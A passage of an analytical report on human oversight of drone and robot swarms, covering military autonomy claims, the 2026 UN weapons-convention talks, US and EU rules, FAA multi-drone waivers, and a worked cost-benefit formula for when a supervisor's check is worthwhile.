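The company Swarmer claims much more than the table shows. It says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones. Fink and Westlake (2026), who disclose that they develop these systems, write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 and that the operator makes the final decision to engage. The mission figure may be accurate, but "supported" could cover anything from navigation for one drone to a coordinated attack, so it is not a count of swarm decisions.

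The claim about Chasiv Yar would matter most if it were confirmed. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that around mid-2024 ten drones cut their communications link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human involved in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed this. Ukraine's official position, according to Small Wars Journal, is that it fields no such systems and prohibits AI in the last stage of an interception. That position is hard to reconcile with Carey's account of drones that complete attacks on their own once jamming has cut the link. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) observes that public information often doesn't show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

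The reported size of an attack is also poor evidence of autonomy. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on 13 March 2026, and swarms may have played a part. But some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of even a few dozen drones to take another two or three years. The main difficulty is building radio networks that let larger groups share data.

Swarms in confirmed use therefore make collective decisions that are closer to dividing up work than to agreeing on one option, but these decisions can still get the wrong person killed. Auterion, the American company behind Nemyx, says that when one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. If medics have reached the damaged truck by then, the second drone could hit them because the operator chose the target before they arrived and nobody has made a new decision since.

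### The agreement under the UN weapons convention

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the general law of war applies to them. On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) describes it as the work of all 128 states in the convention. In a transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, says the elements include a description of the weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk reduction and responsibility.

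The description of lethal autonomous weapons systems could determine which swarms are covered. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, refers to a functionally integrated combination of "one or more weapons", which would let a whole swarm count as one system. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair reads the later version to mean that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended. But he distinguishes between targets that people have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A swarm told to attack any tank in a valley would therefore fall under the description, but one that divides up a column of tanks selected by an officer apparently would not.

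States weakened the text to reach consensus. Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not list them. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the words on control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant human control. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control. The text also falls short of what the ICRC (2026) recommended in a working paper, which was to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. In November, the ICRC was still asking states for such a ban.

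In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed draft wording under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It added that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. Carey would accept the draft's principle but either reject that condition or argue that a commander who opens a cell on a map has enough control to be responsible.

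The convention's review conference then ran from 16 November until early on 21 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. Instead, states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. More than 100 states supported a treaty, and LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among those that supported or would accept one. Because decisions under the convention need consensus, a few objections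 were enough to block a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### The American directive

The US military's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Small Wars Journal criticises it for leaving unclear what is appropriate, especially under jamming. The 2023 version already contains a simple form of Carey's proposal, since it also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that fit its commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request further input.

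In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording may want to check whether the Pentagon has replaced it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan (2026) argues for keeping the present framework but updating its definitions. In a letter about the directive, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would keep adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops.

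Military planners already expect less human involvement, according to an unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the doctrine, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The planners foresee AI initiating actions that humans now initiate, while humans monitor and can at best veto them. They also say future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

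A commander can hardly answer for how a swarm behaves in use if nobody is assigned to monitor it, and monitoring may be patchy. For a report of October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 Pentagon AI projects. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said that their system's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, and according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), some projects were still at an early stage and the principles are guidance, not rules.

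### Human oversight of civil swarms in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, avoid relying on it too much, override it, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. These measures should be proportionate to the risk, the level of autonomy and the setting. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which makes it harder to blame an untrained operator.

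These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). It is also unclear whether a rescue swarm would count as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities among emergency calls. A swarm that chooses which building to search does something similar but doesn't quite match the description.

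If the operator's swarm does count, a mission with no oversight will be hard to reconcile with Article 14, because nobody can use a stop button on robots that are out of radio range. Engineers could program the robots to halt when they lose contact, but a robot that halts in a narrow gap may block the only way to a survivor. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't impose this requirement on an armed swarm used only by the military.

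## A test for relying without oversight, applied to three uses

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, but developers must work out how much a particular swarm needs. The same question arises for swarms that no such law covers. One rough way to answer it is to compare the harm a supervisor prevents with the harm she causes and the time she takes.

### When a check pays for itself

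Let e be the chance that the swarm errs, d the chance that a supervisor catches and corrects an error, and f the chance that she overturns a correct decision. Let L be the loss from an error, W the loss from a wrong override, and C the cost of delay and attention per decision. Without a supervisor, the expected loss per decision is e × L. With her, it is

e × (1 − d) × L + (1 − e) × f × W + C.

Oversight pays when this is the smaller of the two, which simplifies to

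e × d × L > (1 − e) × f × W + C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the swarm gets 2% of its decisions wrong (e), and that the supervisor corrects 50% of the wrong decisions (d) and overturns 5% of the right ones (f). She then corrects an error in 1% of all decisions (0.02 × 0.5) and spoils a correct choice in 4.9% (0.98 × 0.05). Although she is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, she spoils more decisions than she corrects because the swarm makes 49 right decisions for every wrong one. Leaving delay aside, oversight does more good than harm only if an error is more than 4.9 times as harmful as a wrong override.

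The next table changes the example one step at a time. The numbers are still invented.

| Change to the example | Oversight pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9 times a wrong override |
| The swarm errs 10% of the time | 0.9 times |
| The swarm errs 0.2% of the time | 50 times |
| The supervisor is rushed and catches only 10% of errors | 24.5 times |
| Her information is old, so she catches 30% of errors and overturns 10% of correct decisions | 16 times |
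| Each check costs a tenth as much as a wrong override | 14.9 times |

If the link drops out and only 40% of her vetoes get through, she corrects 40% as many errors and spoils 40% as many correct decisions, so the 4.9 doesn't change. But the task takes just as much of her attention, so the threshold in the last row would rise from 14.9 to 29.9. A slow link also makes her judgement worse. If the swarm needs her approval to act, losing the link also stops the swarm, and C then includes the whole wait until the link returns.

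A wrong decision does less harm if it can be reversed. If the robots can leave the wrong block with enough battery to search the other one, the error may delay the search by twenty minutes instead of leading to a death. A wrong override also does less harm if it only holds the robots at the entrance.

There is some evidence for the value of d. The operators studied by Cody and colleagues corrected about half of the swarm's errors on difficult decisions, after allowing for any they introduced. In the study by Pang and Liu, between 11% and 51% of observers noticed a fault, depending on what they had to identify. Values of d in that range would give thresholds from about 5 to 22, but this is only a rough guide because noticing a damaged drone is not the same as correcting a decision. There is even less evidence for f, so an operator would have to measure it with her own staff to use the formula.

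### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats e as known. After 59 missions without an error, the true rate could still be 5%, in which case oversight is worthwhile if an error is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrong override. It could also be 0.1%, which raises that threshold to about 100 times. It is sensible to use an average over the plausible rates, because the single most likely rate after a clean record is zero, which would make oversight look worthless. If every rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the average after 59 clean missions is 1 in 61, or 1.6%.

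Rare catastrophes can determine whether oversight is worthwhile, even if none occurs in a trial. Suppose that most errors do as much harm as a wrong override, but one error in a thousand does 10,000 times as much. The average error does about 11 times as much harm as a wrong override, so oversight becomes worthwhile in the original example. About 90% of that average comes from an event that happens once in 50,000 decisions. Supervisors also may not catch the worst errors more often than milder ones. In one of Pang and Liu's two tasks, observers reported a severe motor fault no more often than a milder one.

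The formula also treats each mission separately, so it undervalues oversight where errors repeat. If 200 swarms run the same software, a supervisor who catches one error may prompt the engineers to withdraw the software from the other 199, but the formula counts only one correction.

Some duties do not depend on expected loss. A fire service, for example, may owe a landowner the chance to say that the smoke comes from a planned burn. The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them, even when the farmer saves on wages and the pesticide drifts into someone else's garden.

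### Crops and environmental monitoring

Spraying a healthy strip of a field wastes some chemical, and wrongly stopping the drones means a second trip. These losses are similar, so under the invented error rates, paying a person to approve each strip isn't worthwhile. Errors in environmental monitoring usually matter even less, because a second flight can often correct a bad map. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that US federal agencies already use drones to map wildfires and find hotspots. The exception is a map that somebody acts on at once, for example by sending a crew into an area it shows as clear.

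Flying is more dangerous, because a heavy drone that leaves its field can kill someone. American rules focus on this risk. Section 107.35 of the federal aviation rules, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, bars anyone from piloting more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Drones over 55 pounds need a separate exemption. Agri-Pulse's *FAA exemption opens up possibilities for agricultural drone swarming* reports that these drones usually required a pilot and a spotter each, so three drones needed six people.

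The drone maker Hylio asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let one pilot fly three such drones without a spotter, including at night (FAA, 2024), and obtained an exemption that ran until 31 March 2026. Farm Policy News' *FAA Exemption Expands Drone Use in Ag* reports an estimate that one skilled operator with three drones can cover 150 acres an hour. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, six people would cost $1.20 an acre and one would cost 20 cents. The other five would be worth paying for only if they prevented more than $1 of harm per acre.

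The exemption is evidence that a regulator will accept one person in charge of several heavy drones, but it is not evidence about collective decisions, since three drones can spray three parts of a field without making any joint decision. The more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators listed in the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) are not evidence about collective decisions either, since many of them may fly one drone at a time.

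A waiver for Rhoman Aerospace, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026), shows how tightly the agency can draw an operating envelope. It let one pilot fly up to five small drones between 1 and 12 July 2026, on these conditions among others:

- The drones fly only by day, below 400 feet, and in a place closed to outsiders.
- Trained observers watch the airspace for at least two miles around.
- The drones follow routes that somebody has planned in advance, inside an electronic boundary.
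- Each drone carries its own system for ending the flight safely if its control system fails.
- The control station warns the pilot if a drone loses its link or crosses the boundary.
- The flights stop if the pilot and an observer can no longer talk to each other.

Drones on planned routes have few decisions left to make. The pilot must also ensure that one drone's failure does not interfere with the others. This is fairly easy with five drones on separate routes, but much harder with robots that act on one another's messages, because a single partly broken robot can hold back the group.

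In August 2025, the FAA proposed a wider set of rules, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency would decide case by case whether to approve plans to fly several drones. Companies with higher-risk operations would need a "flight coordinator" to oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, but the coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) interprets the proposal to mean that flights would be mostly autonomous, with very little involvement from the person supervising. On that reading, the supervisor would have a veto but seldom use it.

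In July 2026, a US transport department official said the final rule would closely follow the published version (FedScoop, *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). It was still under review in early December, with a legal deadline of 7 December (AVweb, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

### Fires and collapsed buildings

No field trial of a swarm that chooses where to search for survivors seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The most similar trials are in firefighting. KJZZ's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026) describes large drones built by the Californian company Seneca, which work in groups of five and together carry 500 to 1,000 gallons of foam. Their software measures distance and wind, then calculates the angle and speed for releasing the foam. Firefighters direct the drones, and one operator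 can control all five, according to Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload*.

So far the drones have fought only planned burns in California, with Seneca's staff present. The fire department in Aspen, Colorado, hopes to be the first to run them on its own, perhaps in 2027. Its deputy chief wants to send them to remote lightning strikes while the fires are still smouldering. In these cases a wrong override could do more harm than an error by the drones, because foam dropped on a warm rock wastes little, while a fire left alone may reach the town. That favours letting the drones drop foam without a check once a firefighter has confirmed there is a fire. But the comparison needs a value for e, and Joe Stutler, a firefighter with nearly 60 years' experience, told the reporter, "I haven't seen any results."

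Airbus tried a more centralised arrangement near Nîmes in France. Four drones and a light aircraft sent images to a mobile command centre, where software combined them with weather and satellite data. The software then calculated flight paths and release points for a helicopter and a second aircraft that stood in for a water bomber, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Airbus links aircraft, drones, and AI for networked wildfire response* (2026). The drones gathered evidence but did not choose among options. If their sensors had shared a flaw, the software could have sent the helicopter to the wrong place.

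In the earthquake street, a swarm error and a wrong override by the operator do equal harm, because both send the robots into the empty block. With d at 50% and f at 5%, and if delay does no harm, a check helps only if the swarm errs more than 9.1% of the time. If searching the wrong block lowers the survivor's chance of living by 60 percentage points, and each minute of delay lowers it by 0.1 points, a twenty-minute check helps only if the swarm errs more than 15% of the time.

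The information she gets from a check matters more than whether she makes one. Suppose she spends two minutes asking the neighbours who was at home, and this raises d to 80% and lowers f to 1%. The check is then worth making if the swarm errs more than 1.6% of the time, which includes a swarm that is right 98% of the time. She should ask the neighbours and skip the long camera flight. These numbers are invented too, but the comparison supports reserving her time for information the robots cannot get.

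### Human targets

If a supervisor wrongly stops an attack, a lawful target gets away. The commander can also choose not to send the swarm, which gives up every correct attack but kills nobody by mistake. With the original numbers and no penalty for delay, the best choice depends on how bad a mistaken attack is compared with letting a lawful target go.

| An error is worse by a factor of | Choice with the lowest expected loss |
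|---|---|
| Less than 4.9 | Send the swarm unsupervised |
| 4.9 to 93 | Send it with a supervisor |
| More than 93 | Do not send it |

The upper limit arises because the supervised swarm still attacks wrongly in 1% of decisions and correctly in 93%. If approvals take only seconds and the supervisor catches 10% of errors instead of 50%, supervision is the best choice only for factors between about 25 and 52. Hurried supervision therefore gives a commander little reason to send a swarm that he would otherwise keep back. A commander who thinks killing a civilian is a hundred times as bad as letting a soldier escape should not send this swarm under either level of supervision.

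A commander may sometimes have good reason to put a higher value on W, because the soldier who escapes may kill several people tomorrow. But the commander would still need to know e, and for human targets nobody can measure it well in advance, because a person's status can change in seconds when he surrenders and an enemy can stage the evidence. Many people would also refuse to weigh a civilian's life against a military gain, and the law forbids attacking civilians whatever the gain.

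For this use, the formula is most useful for showing how little an approval adds when the supervisor can't tell good targets from bad ones. It doesn't justify removing her. Published trials don't fill the gap in the evidence either. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, reports eight weeks of Army experiments with a swarm of eight aircraft, but describes their purpose as tasks such as surveillance and reconnaissance. A surveillance error is often reversible unless someone fires because of it.

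### Asking a person only when the robots disagree

A swarm could save its operator's attention by acting on clear decisions and referring the rest to her. Physical tests in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) used a stopping rule that would suit this approach. Fifty Kilobots started evenly split between two options, and each run ended once 70% had favoured the same option for a minute, or after 20 minutes. In the street, the robots could enter a block once a lasting majority favours it, and call the operator if no such majority forms in time.

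This works well when robots err independently. If eleven robots are each right 70% of the time and refer the decision to the operator whenever fewer than nine agree, they would refer 69% of missions, including 99% of those in which the majority is wrong. In the missions where nine or more agreed, the majority would be wrong about once in 500. The robots must compare the opinions they held before hearing from one another, because copying can turn a narrow lead into near unanimity.

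If the pump also misleads all eleven robots on one mission in ten, they agree completely on those missions and never call the operator. The decisions they refer to her are then wrong 11% of the time, while the ones they act on alone are wrong 26% of the time, so she spends her attention on the safer group. Robots disagree when their errors differ, so their disagreement can't alert her to an error they all share.

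Firefighting drones could easily share errors of this kind. The review *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures for wildfire detection and suppression* (Baydemir, 2026) lists smoke that degrades cameras and hot surfaces that sensors mistake for fire. Five drones with the same thermal camera may all mistake the same metal roof for a fire. A better alarm would use information from outside the vote, such as a map of known heat sources, a different type of sensor or a check that conditions are still within the tested range, but it would still miss causes that nobody had thought of.

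### Reviewing a sample and widening permission

Random review can find errors the robots share because it doesn't rely on the robots to flag uncertain decisions. The sample has to include decisions on which they agreed. Suppose a crop swarm makes 1,000 decisions in a season and an agronomist checks a random 100 of them by walking the field. If the swarm errs 2% of the time, she should find about two errors, with a 13% chance of finding none. If a dirty lens has raised the rate to 10%, she should find about ten and is almost certain to find at least one. This takes a tenth of the work of checking everything, but it doesn't catch errors in the other 900 decisions, so it suits frequent, reversible choices much better than decisions in a rescue.

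Regulators can widen a swarm's permission in steps as its record grows. The proposed Part 108 would create some of these steps. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company with a simple permit could fly only over areas in the lowest three of five population categories and would need a certificate for the others. Hylio's chief executive called his exemption "precedent-setting", but a precedent doesn't show how safely the drones fly. One company's clean flights are also weak evidence that another's drones are safe. Planned burns are weak evidence about wildfires, and Baydemir lists their limited realism among the weaknesses of the research.

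The formula gives a rough idea of how many missions a swarm should complete without an error before oversight stops. If d is 50%, f is 5% and delay does no harm, checking does more harm than good once the swarm's error rate falls below about 1% when an error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override, or below about 0.1% when it is a hundred times as harmful. By the usual trial count, showing that the error rate is that low takes about 300 missions without an error in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

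A rescue team that sends out its swarm twenty times a year would need 150 years to complete 3,000 missions. A crop swarm that makes a hundred decisions a day could make 3,000 in a month, but decisions made in the same field and in the same weather should count as far fewer independent tests.
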